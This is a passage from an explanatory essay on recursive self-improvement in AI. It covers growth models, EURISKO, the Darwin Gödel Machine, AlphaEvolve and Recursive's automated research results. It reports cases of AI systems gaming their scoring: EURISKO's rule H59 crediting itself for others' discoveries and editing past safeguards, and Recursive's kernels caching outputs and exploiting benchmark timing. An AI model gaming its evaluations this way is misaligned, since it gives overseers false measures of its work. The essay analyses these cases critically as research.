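In the comments, Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and objected that it left out the usual components of even the simplest growth models. The model has no separate terms for the number of engineers, the money invested or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Hanson also thought it was an open question which AI systems would have this kind of feedback. Yudkowsky replied that the equation only shows how a system changes when progress depends on its own output instead of on elapsed time. He expected most AI systems not to take off, and said that a loop whose output stopped growing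 could remain stuck for a billion years.

Hanson's objection matters most for the number of engineers. The historical doublings relied on a growing workforce, so a fixed group of uploads might need more than 18 subjective months per doubling. But as Yudkowsky acknowledged, cheaper computing power would let the uploads run more copies of themselves.

### What a minimum generation time does

To reach infinite speed in 36 months, the uploads would have to design, manufacture and install the hardware for the tenth doubling in about a day and for the twentieth in a minute and a half. A minimum generation time rules this out. Ord shows that even if generations keep getting shorter, they may not shrink fast enough, however large the gains.

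For example, suppose second-generation chips are twice as fast as first-generation ones, third-generation chips are three times as fast as the first, and so on. The first four generations take 18, 9, 6 and 4.5 months. Each generation is shorter than the last, but their total length grows without limit, so infinitely many generations can't fit into a finite time. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with noticing that they would fit if speed rose with the square of the generation number, but not if it rose only in proportion to that number.

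A minimum generation time is a stricter limit. If the uploads can never complete a doubling in less than three months, the first three doublings still take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, but the fourth takes three months instead of 2.25, and so does every later one.

| Doublings completed | Months at human speed | Months with no minimum | Months with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
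| 5 | 90 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 180 | just under 36 | 52.5 |
| 20 | 360 | just under 36 | 82.5 |

With the minimum, growth becomes exponential after the third doubling, so the curve has no vertical asymptote, meaning there is no date at which speed would become infinite. Speeds then still rise 16-fold each year, compared with 1.6-fold when ordinary engineers do the work, and the first ten doublings take a little over four years instead of 15.

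Ord thinks AI development is particularly likely to run into such a minimum. If each turn of the loop brings the same percentage gain, he writes, progress would start as an exponential at the pace of human research and accelerate while AI shortens the generations. It would settle into a faster exponential when the generations can't get any shorter, then level off as the room for improvement runs out.

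Hertling gives an example of why generations might stay long. An AI has 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each one needs ten hours of training and two hours of testing. If the AI needs all the available computers just to run, it can't test many ideas in parallel, and testing them one after another takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. An AI with better research judgement could narrow the list to the 100 best ideas and finish in 50 days. But each idea would still take 12 hours to train and test, and a new chip also has to spend months in a factory.

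### Rising difficulty

The gains may also shrink because each improvement is harder than the last. In the updated version of his post, Naam drops the claim that an AI would design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. He instead gives the AI the same advantage as the team that built it, so the intelligence of successive AIs levels off at four times the team's. He still concludes that there is no takeoff unless difficulty rises linearly or very nearly linearly.

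The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose the effort of designing a mind of intelligence N is N^p, and the team, whose intelligence is 1, can build a mind of intelligence 2. A mind of intelligence x supplies x times as much effort, so it can build one of intelligence 2x^(1/p). The series levels off at

2^(p/(p−1))

This is 4 when p is 2, as in Naam's example. It is 8 when p is 1.5, and 2,048 when p is 1.1. Improvement eventually stops in all three cases, but few people would say that an AI 2,048 times as intelligent as the team that built it had failed to take off.

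Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* raises two further objections. One is that an AI can copy itself, so its successor never has to be less intelligent than it is. The other is that Naam's calculation makes each mind do all the work of designing its successor from scratch. If each mind can start from its own design and work only on the difference, the series runs 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and has no ceiling, though it gains slightly less than 2 each time, so growth still slows in percentage terms.

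The other objection is that the calculation holds computing power fixed. If the first AI has twice the computing power of its makers and each successor has twice that of the one before, Naam's series becomes 2, 4, 8, 16, even if every mind starts from nothing. But someone has to build this hardware, so progress again depends on factories.

Naam based the N² assumption on computational chemistry, where doubling the size of a system roughly quadruples the computation needed, even with the fastest approximate methods. Gwern points out that people and AI systems rarely need to solve a problem exactly or with a general method. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from known structures, so it does not have to simulate every atom's movement. A task can therefore look intractable until someone finds a different way to do it.

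The computer scientist Edward Felten made a broader case for diminishing returns in January 2018, in a post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy center. For more than 30 years, chess programs had gained rating points at a steady rate, although the computing power available to them and the performance of their algorithms had both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bring only linear gains in its ability to design the next one. Felten expresses this by making the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

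dI/dt = k log I

Intelligence then grows roughly as t log t, barely faster than linearly. Felten considers this kind of return very plausible for machine design but says nobody can know for sure. Yudkowsky mentioned an equation of the same form to Hanson in 2008, when explaining that feedback doesn't always lead to runaway growth. They disagree about which equation describes AI research.

Whether chess programs improved linearly depends on the scale. In the Elo ratings used in chess, a player with a 100-point advantage has an expected score of 64 percent, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. Felten estimates that programs gained about 50 points a year. That is linear growth in Elo, but it means their odds against an opponent of fixed strength grew exponentially, by about a third each year. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a response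 to readers, Felten accepts that the two scales make the same predictions. He defends Elo as more natural because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

That is a good reason to use Elo for ranking people, but it doesn't show how much a better designer speeds up design. One reader replied that players have an order but no natural distance between them, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. The perturbation test avoids this problem because it measures how much sooner the next version arrives, and time has a standard scale. Neither Felten nor Naam had such a measurement for AI research, so both had to argue from other fields.

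Results can also be large despite diminishing returns. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882, with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016 rated 3358. Against Carlsen, Komodo would have an expected score of 94 percent in a single game and would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Felten expected progress in chess to level off within a few years, because researchers had estimated a perfect player's rating at around 3600 and the best programs were already close. Even so, a perfect player would have an expected score of about 98 percent against Carlsen at his peak.

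## EURISKO, the Darwin Gödel Machine and other programs that rewrite themselves

Intel's engineers could redesign their computers but not their own brains, whereas a program that stores its methods as data can edit them. From 1976 into the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed a program of this kind called EURISKO. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky wrote that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He considered it more recursive than people or natural selection because it could change both its rules and the rules it used to change them.

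EURISKO grew out of AM, a 1976 program that started with basic ideas about sets and searched for interesting mathematics. AM defined each concept with a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. The code for "set of sets", for example, checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. AM could make a new concept by changing this code, perhaps by replacing "set" with "list". It reached prime numbers by singling out the factorizations that are pairs and looking at which numbers they belong to.

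AM later slowed down. In *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper on the newer program, Lenat explains that AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and that changes to definitions that long rarely produced anything useful. AM also had no way to find new heuristics (rules of thumb) for the new fields it opened up, so Lenat decided to make heuristics another subject for the program to explore.

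### Rules that edit rules

The first results were terrible, because each of AM's rules had an IF part and a THEN part, some of them more than a page long, and almost any change to a page of code breaks it. Lenat solved this by dividing each rule among dozens of small labeled fields, called slots. One slot might contain a quick test of whether the rule could be relevant, another a slower test of whether it was, and a third the instructions for creating new concepts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small changes often made sense again.

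Every concept also had a score from 0 to 1,000 for its worth to the program. The score fell if work on the concept wasted computer time and rose if changes to it were fruitful. EURISKO picked a task from its ranked lists, ran the rules that seemed relevant, and recorded how well they did. Since the rules were concepts too, a task could be to improve a rule, and EURISKO used its ordinary rules for this as well.

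In one of Lenat's examples, a rule called H12 had been useful many times. EURISKO had another rule for generalizing anything with such a record, so it added generalizing H12 to its list of tasks. When it reached that task, it applied a third rule, which made a copy of H12, called H12′, and changed the AND between the conditions in its quick test to OR. The copy passed the quick test much more often, because only one of the conditions had to hold. But it passed the slower test no more often than H12, and the quick test took about as long as before.

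The change had achieved nothing, so EURISKO deleted H12′. It then wrote several new rules that would each have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions. Others prohibited generalizing the quick test, or changing the main connective in any slot. A single failure is weak evidence for such broad prohibitions, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and tracked the results. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

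Unlike a self-compiling compiler's list of optimizations, EURISKO's list of methods grew out of its own mistakes. But the lesson from H12′ was only a prohibition, which saves time but doesn't suggest anything new to try. Lenat also estimated that testing a rule takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, since the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to find out whether the rule works. Each improvement to EURISKO's methods therefore took longer than an improvement to whatever it was designing.

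Some rules exploited EURISKO's scoring system. H59, one of the first rules that the program wrote, quickly reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This kind of exploit was hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the program into code that the rules could not modify. Another machine-written rule called for deleting all machine-written rules on the grounds that they were terrible, but EURISKO happened to delete that rule early on.

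Lenat stored the program's main control loop as editable data so that EURISKO could improve it too. Every attempt caused bugs, which Lenat attributed partly to the program's limited knowledge of programming. In practice, EURISKO could improve its rules but not the procedure that chose and ran them.

### Fleets and circuits

EURISKO's best-known success was in a national tournament for the science-fiction wargame Traveller. Each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 adjustable parameters, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships. Lenat entered by hand 146 concepts describing the game, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships.

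The program made variations on this fleet and simulated battles between them, which took two to 30 minutes each. After a battle, it compared the two fleets and wrote rules that would have favored the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles and, if several survived, designed new fleets to decide between those rules. The variations were random at first, but the rules increasingly guided them. The process took 1,300 hours of computer time.

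The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missiles. Nearly all the other players had fleets of about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire reduced EURISKO's fleet to 81 ships and the opponent's to 15. After the fourth exchange, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. The fifth ended the battle. EURISKO won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

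For 1982, the organizers changed the rules to eliminate the weaknesses that EURISKO had exploited. EURISKO won again, with very fast ships that had no armor. One of its heuristics from the previous year, which recommended designs that were nearly but not quite extreme, quickly led to a ship that filled a key role in the new fleet. The 1981 fleet was largely useless under the new rules, so this is some evidence that EURISKO had become better at designing fleets. But Lenat did not report how well the program would have done without the heuristics it had learned in 1981.

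Lenat made a more direct comparison in a simulation of biological evolution, in which animals competed and the fittest had mutated offspring. Random mutations produced almost no progress. EURISKO then learned rules about which changes tended to help when combined, such as weaker defenses with greater sensitivity to nearby predators, and used them to choose mutations. Progress became rapid, though Lenat gives no figures. The rules clearly improved the search for better animals, but the experiment did not test whether they also helped EURISKO find better rules.

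Many of the tournament discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first such hit still left enough crew. Lenat acknowledged that the program had learned little about real naval warfare. He also pointed out that a program using a simulator based on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could never arrive at Einstein's. The same limit applies to any loop that uses a simulator as its evaluator.

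EURISKO also designed components for three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers. It generated a device, worked out how its outputs depended on its inputs, and checked whether it did something useful with less space, less power or fewer parts than known devices. Working with basic materials and electric fields, it quickly rediscovered the silicon diode and the MOSFET, a common type of transistor. The project's expert, the electrical engineer James Gibbons, thought this level was too low. The team moved EURISKO on to the paths current takes through a device, and Gibbons would find ways to build whatever looked promising.

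After this change, rules about symmetry led almost immediately to a simple device that computes both NAND, which is true unless both inputs are true, and OR, which is true if at least one is. The device became the basic building block of the team's designs. Overall, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the work took around ten times as long as the work on the fleets. EURISKO did the searching, but a person decided to search at a different level, which made the search more productive.

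### Lenat's share of the work

Lenat also helped with the fleets. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* says he left EURISKO running in his office each night and read the results in the morning. He deleted rules that seemed wrong and raised the scores of those he liked. Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the first tournament victory and EURISKO 40 percent, and said neither could have won alone. By this account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them. Lenat recognized the importance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time.

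For decades, hardly anyone could check this account. Lenat had not shared the code and later said he had no copy. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* finding it in November 2023 in a public archive of old Stanford files, which had kept Lenat's directory behind a password until his death. A programmer then got EURISKO running with almost no changes, using a modern revival of the Lisp system it was written for. seveno4's *EURISKO* provides the code and instructions, so anyone can now let the program run without a person weeding out its rules every morning.

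### Why EURISKO ran out of progress

EURISKO's progress slowed in more than one field. During one run, it ran out of things to try in Traveller, and after a few days it merged the shrinking list of fleet tasks back into its general list for games. In mathematics, it started with about 200 concepts, evaluated another thousand over 500 hours, and rated 200 of those as interesting, including 11 valuable rules and seven useful kinds of slot. Lenat was disappointed that none of the new rules specific to mathematics was powerful. He suggested that people had already explored elementary mathematics too thoroughly, or that the program represented it too rigidly.

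The second suggestion became central to Lenat's account. AM had worked because many useful mathematical ideas happen to be short programs in Lisp, so a small change to one useful idea often gave another. Rules of thumb don't match Lisp in this way, so Lenat had to create a match with the slots. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, likewise give representation a "crucial and unique role", and ask where the meaning of a program's discoveries lies. A representation that suits one field may not suit the next, so EURISKO kept needing new slots, about one for every seven new rules. It could add some of these itself. When its circuits began to have hundreds of parts, it split the slot for parts into separate ones for gates, wires and so on. But Lenat did most of the work of making rules editable, so much of the program's ability to improve itself came from outside the loop. According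 to Yudkowsky, this work took up most of the thinking that went into EURISKO.

After partly rebuilding both programs, Haase (1987) reached a related conclusion in *Discovery Systems*, that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can build further concepts from the ones it discovers. Suppose a program has 100 concepts and one way of combining them in pairs. It can form about 10,000 combinations and must then stop, unless it can combine those too, in which case the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

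Haase's example of a failure is the step that took AM from lists to numbers. One of its rules replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so that any two lists of the same length became identical. A list of five Ts could then stand for the number five. But the rule recognized only the few relationships between lists that Lenat had built in, and it could do nothing further with the lists of Ts it produced. AM used the rule once, and although it led to one of the program's best discoveries, it did not improve AM's ability to make more.

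A few years after EURISKO, Lenat offered the simpler explanation that the program had too little knowledge. *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) argues that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so the more they know, the faster they learn. EURISKO contained about ten thousand pieces of knowledge, compared with roughly a billion for a six-year-old. Lenat had therefore started Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge by hand, and predicted that from about the end of 1994 it would be cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own. In 2007, 13 years after that date, Hall concluded that every attempt to build a program that keeps learning had failed.

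Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO lacked "insight", the kind of abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. It changed itself either blindly or by simple rules, and too few of these changes led to further ones. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which the commenter found quite plausible. Another argued that human insights run out in the same way, and that endless gains from applying some rule or rule about rules were a fantasy.

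"Insight" is hard to test because the term doesn't explain what the missing ability consists of. Haase gives a more useful account, identifying what a self-improving program needs and showing a rule that did not provide it. In all of these explanations, access to its own rules was not enough for EURISKO. It also had to be good at choosing changes, and the changes it made did little to improve that ability.

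### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models now supply much of what EURISKO lacked. They have broad general knowledge and program well, so they can often edit a page of code without breaking it. This has revived interest in the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would increase its expected success. Nobody found a feasible way to build one. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduces a system that tests its changes instead of proving that they will help.

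The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a language model and a scaffold. In each round, it selects some of these agents as parents. Each parent creates a new agent by editing the code of its own scaffold, for example by changing its tools or instructions. The DGM scores the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it meets the criteria for keeping it. Because older agents remain in the archive, the DGM can pursue several lines of development at once and return to an older agent if the newest ones stop improving. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

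The design relies on editing an agent's code being a programming task. If an agent becomes better at programming, it should also become better at editing itself, so a single score would measure both abilities. This is plausible up to a point, but an agent that improves itself must be able to decide which part of a complex system to redesign as well as fix bugs, and someone who is good at fixing reported bugs is not necessarily good at making that decision.

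The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor designed around this difference, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be a good parent. The drawback is that the system has to create and test some descendants before it can judge an agent, just as EURISKO had to create and test concepts before it could judge a rule.

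The DGM's agents cannot change how the system maintains the archive or selects parents, so the procedure for choosing what to build on never improves. The paper leaves allowing such changes for future work. The restriction prevents an agent from getting credit for discoveries it did not make, as H59 did, but an agent could still gain by exploiting a weakness in the programming problems.

Other systems allow more self-modification. Gödel Agent can rewrite its own code while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent creates new tools for itself while it works on a software problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, a 2026 system, also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable. EURISKO's control loop was editable too, but EURISKO couldn't make good use of that. Language models are much better programmers than EURISKO was, so these systems are a fairer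 test of whether letting a program edit everything helps.

Programs that rewrite themselves usually don't change the evaluator that scores them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external standard. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is an exception because it also replaces its evaluators, but it tests each new one against fixed objectives or human judgments.

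### Better products and better improvers

A rising score shows that a system has become better at its task. The reply to the compiler comparison also requires the system to have become better at making improvements. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined how often researchers test for this. They collected papers posted up to October 17, 2026 whose titles or abstracts mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant, and found 90 studies in which researchers built and tested a loop they described as recursive self-improvement.

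Some researchers think the most informative test is a swap test. They give an improver from early in a run and one from later in the run the same starting system and budget, then compare the systems the two produce. This is a version of Yudkowsky's perturbation test that changes only the designer. No one ran such a test on EURISKO, but with the recovered code someone could now give Lenat's original rules, with and without the ones EURISKO wrote, the same unfamiliar game and the same computer time.

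Tracking gains over a run cannot show whether the improver got better, because the system it works on changes too. Suppose systems A and B both score zero, but any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 points and B's by 0.8. If the early improver worked on A and the later one on B, the later one would look eight times as good, although the two are equally skilled. Gains can also shrink while the improver gets better, because the system is approaching the highest possible score.

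The DGM's developers instead compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. This is a good test of whether self-modification improves results over a whole run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so a difference in their results does not show that a later improver would improve the same system more than an earlier one would.

Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed a better improver. Chen and colleagues sorted them by the comparison they reported:

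| Comparison | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, same starting system, equal budgets | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver, same starting system, budgets not stated to be equal | 3 |
| Changing improver and fixed improver over a whole run | 7 |
| Some other comparison, such as with a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

In 22 of the 23 studies with a comparison, the self-improving system did better. However, only four of the 26 studies ran a full swap test. Three of these found that the later improver was better. The fourth, STOP, compared an original improver with a self-improved one on the same tasks and found mixed results.

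MetaRSI provides the clearest positive result. It took two copies of an existing system and improved one with the original improver and the other with an updated version, with the same budget for each. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. So a program can become better at improving things, at least once and for the kind of system tested.

This is hard to establish. Weco, the company behind the 2026 system AIDE², calls the swap test an "ignition test" and reported that its own comparison of improvers was inconclusive. Hyperagents tested whether its gains carried over to new tasks, but it moved the improver together with the agent it had improved, so either could have been responsible.

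Part of a reported gain can also be luck. Chen and colleagues consider a loop that tries 99 changes that have no effect and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. Because scores vary by chance, it will accept about four of them. If the typical random error is two percentage points, the recorded score will rise by about five points even though the system has not improved. Testing the final system on new problems would reveal this. Sixty percent of the 90 studies tested the system on problems that had played no part in selecting changes, but only 22 percent repeated the whole loop and tested the results properly.

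The first of these percentages is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the initial classification, and in 174 of its 177 disagreements with a human coder, a third reader sided with the human. In the human-coded sample, only 45 percent of such studies used entirely separate problems. The figures on improvers are more reliable because a separate coder checked every comparison, but they cover only 26 studies, and the search missed research that doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Among 20 well-known earlier and recent works chosen by other researchers, eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP had a full swap test.

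A successful swap test covers only one update. MetaRSI's updated improver produced 47 percent more improvement than the original. The gains would compound if every further update had the same effect, but if each added less than the one before, the improver could level off, like Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler. Ord expects an agent to run out of ways to redesign its own scaffold, which suggests that systems with fixed weights would level off, but a single comparison cannot show whether they do. Chen and colleagues would accept a claim of compounding only after repeated swap tests in which the advantage kept growing, with the total cost reported. The cost matters because two improvers can have equal budgets in the test even though one was far more expensive to create.

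## AlphaEvolve and AI that speeds up its own training

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the code around a language model but cannot improve the model itself. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can do so indirectly. It runs on Google's Gemini models and has improved some of the code used to train them. Gemini's weights stay the same during an AlphaEvolve run, but a later Gemini model can benefit from improvements that an earlier one found, so the loop includes the model that does the designing.

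### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people define the "what" and AlphaEvolve works out the "how". The user supplies a complete program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes a scoring function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

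AlphaEvolve then repeats a short cycle. It takes one program from its database as a parent, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt. A Gemini model replies with edits, each with a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, scores the resulting program and adds it to the database. The best programs tend to become parents in later rounds, but the database also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.

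Scoring a program can take seconds or around 100 hours of computing time. AlphaEvolve can reduce this time by running easy tests first and dropping the programs that fail them. A bad suggestion from Gemini does little harm if the scoring function catches it. But AlphaEvolve can't work without a scoring function, which rules out problems that require manual experiments.

Writing a good scoring function can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts working for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide the system to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve does much of the designer's job, but only after people have chosen the problem and decided what counts as a solution.

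### What Google gained

One of the problems was wasted capacity in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if its processors are half idle. AlphaEvolve looked for a better formula for ranking the machines that could take a given job. It tested candidate formulas in a simulator that used records of past workloads, and the team checked the best one on recent workloads not used in the search. That formula is a few lines long and recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

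AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by splitting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and on many details of the chip. The team collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed. AlphaEvolve developed rules for choosing a tile size using half of these shapes, and the team tested the rules on the other half. On average, the kernel ran 23 percent faster than with rules written by experts, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

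Amdahl's law explains why a 23 percent kernel speedup cut total training time by only 1 percent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19 percent of its own running time. If that saving is 1 percent of training time, the kernel takes up about 5 percent of training, so reducing its running time to zero would save only about 5 percent.

The effect on the engineers may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that tuning the kernel used to take several months of dedicated work, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts it at weeks. The system needed days, so the experts could spend the saved time on other parts of training.

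AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit used for matrix multiplication in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. But the chip would probably have had this improvement anyway, because the tools that turn a circuit description into logic gates independently caught it later in the design process.

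In another test, AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimized. The code ran attention, the core computation of most modern language models, for a model already in use. AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel 32 percent faster and the steps before and after it 15 percent faster. The original code served as the reference, much as GCC did for Claude's compiler, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. A self-compiling compiler could not have found these improvements, because its list of optimizations is fixed. Novikov and colleagues suggest adding such discoveries to existing compilers.

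*AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind's May 2026 progress report, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to discard from a cache, a small store of recently used data. Similar work had taken people months. AlphaEvolve also helped the payments company Klarna double the training speed of one of its largest models. The report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

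Klarna's gain was probably so much larger because its model had more room for improvement, whereas Google's experts had already tuned the Gemini kernel by hand. The doubling is little evidence of a strong self-improvement loop, because a second attempt on the same model would have less to improve.

### How much feedback 1 percent provides

Suppose each generation of Gemini finds a way to make training 1 percent faster. After ten generations, training is about 10 percent faster (1.01^10 = 1.105). Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say that the feedback takes months. If each generation took six months without these speedups, all of it spent on training, ten generations would take about 57 months instead of 60.

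In this example, the gains accumulate without any feedback, because every generation finds the same 1 percent no matter how fast training has become. To add feedback, let E be the efficiency of training, starting at 1, and suppose that a model's ability to find speed-ups rises in proportion to E. Then each generation improves efficiency by E percent:

E_next = E(1 + 0.01E)

This corresponds to r = 2 in the growth equation, but after ten generations E is only 1.110, compared with 1.105 without feedback. Nobody could reliably detect such a small difference in real training runs. If the first gain were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, E would reach 6.1 after ten generations with feedback and 2.6 without it. So a record of small gains can't show whether the feedback is strong or absent.

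The assumption that ability rises in proportion to efficiency is generous. If Google trains a model in 99 days instead of 100, it gets the same model a day sooner, and AlphaEvolve would find no more improvements with it than if training had taken the full 100 days. Faster training leads to a more capable model only if Google uses the saved computing time to improve the next one.

Google could train a larger model, or train the same one for longer. But 1 percent more computing power barely improves a model's abilities, and developers usually use several times more to get a clear improvement. Google could also run more experiments. If the same speed-up applied to them, a budget for 1,000 experiments would cover 1,010. The extra ten might include a valuable discovery, depending on the research judgement of whoever chose them.

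Novikov and colleagues propose a more direct route, still only a plan in 2025, of training the next model on what AlphaEvolve achieves. Gemini could then learn to produce on its own some of the results it now finds only after thousands of suggestions and tests. They expect this would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too.

Yudkowsky's perturbation test gives a different result here than it did for the compiler. If someone made Gemini's training ten times cheaper, Google could afford a much larger model or many more experiments, and the next AlphaEvolve would probably be better. The feedback is therefore above zero, but it is weak at present because AlphaEvolve has sped up training so little.

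### Whether better models find larger gains

The evidence is better for the other half of the loop, in which a more capable model makes AlphaEvolve more effective. AlphaEvolve did clearly worse at finding faster ways to multiply matrices when it was limited to a single small model. Its predecessor, FunSearch, had gained nothing from larger models.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI developer Prime Intellect, compares 18 models on a task closer to AI research. The task is a speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible by improving the optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training. Each of the 153 runs used eight powerful graphics processors (GPUs), and some lasted eight days. No person helped the models during a run.

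Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best result for each model. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, but it ran for 8.7 days, longer than any other leading model. Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, can be compared more fairly because they used the same scaffold for about three days each. Opus 4.8 closed 39.4 percent of the gap and Opus 5 closed 53.6 percent. This difference suggests that a newer model can find larger improvements to training, though some of it may be luck, since these are each model's best runs.

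### Recursive's system and small models

Recursive, a company that aims to build self-improving AI, has automated a similar cycle. Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It pursues many ideas at once and combines the promising ones. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), published on June 11, reports new records on three benchmarks.

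| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one GPU | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 kernels | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first benchmark scores a model by the average number of bits it needs to encode each byte of unfamiliar text, so lower is better. A community of several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents set the previous record. Recursive's version trained to the same quality about 1.3 times as fast as theirs. When the system started from a basic design instead, it improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, just ahead of the community's best. Recursive notes that the models inside its system may already have learned many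 of the public techniques.

The speedrun result is a gain of less than 3 percent on a task that people had been optimizing for more than a year. On the kernel benchmark, where a score of 1 is the estimated hardware limit, the system closed 18 percent of the remaining gap to that limit.

Recursive chose these tasks partly because they have clear measures and give fast results, but BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports attempts to cheat on all three. Some kernels, for example, saved their outputs for reuse or exploited the way the benchmark measured time. Like EURISKO's rule that assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries, these kernels raised their scores without doing better work. Recursive had to make its automatic checks stricter as the search became more capable.

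Tricks that help a model trained for five minutes may not help one trained for months. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from its speedrun would scale up, or that anyone would use them to train real models. Kernel improvements seem more likely to carry over, because a large model can run the same kernels as a small one. Google applied AlphaEvolve's improvement directly to Gemini's training, so that gain didn't depend on small-scale results carrying over to larger models.

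The small models that Recursive trained were far too weak to do research, so they could not improve the system that built them. In a July 1 talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Recursive's chief executive, Socher (2026), called research of this kind an important milestone but said "it's not actual RSI" (recursive self-improvement). RSI would require an AI that recognized its own shortcomings, had access to every part of itself from training to scaffold, and fixed those shortcomings in its next version.

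Later that month, Recursive agreed to buy $410 million of cloud computing from Amazon Web Services over several years. In Amazon's announcement (2026), Socher said that as Recursive's research loops run on their own, its advantage "will compound". The June results can't test this forecast because they show what one system achieved on three tasks, not whether it became better at research.

### Flint

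In October 2026, Recursive released Flint, a much larger coding model that runs on a laptop. Flint has 40 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 2.5 billion of them to generate each token (a word or piece of a word). According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a "small team of people and agents" built it from scratch in under four months. The company says Flint is the best coding model of its type with fewer than 50 billion parameters, and up to twice as fast as comparable models.

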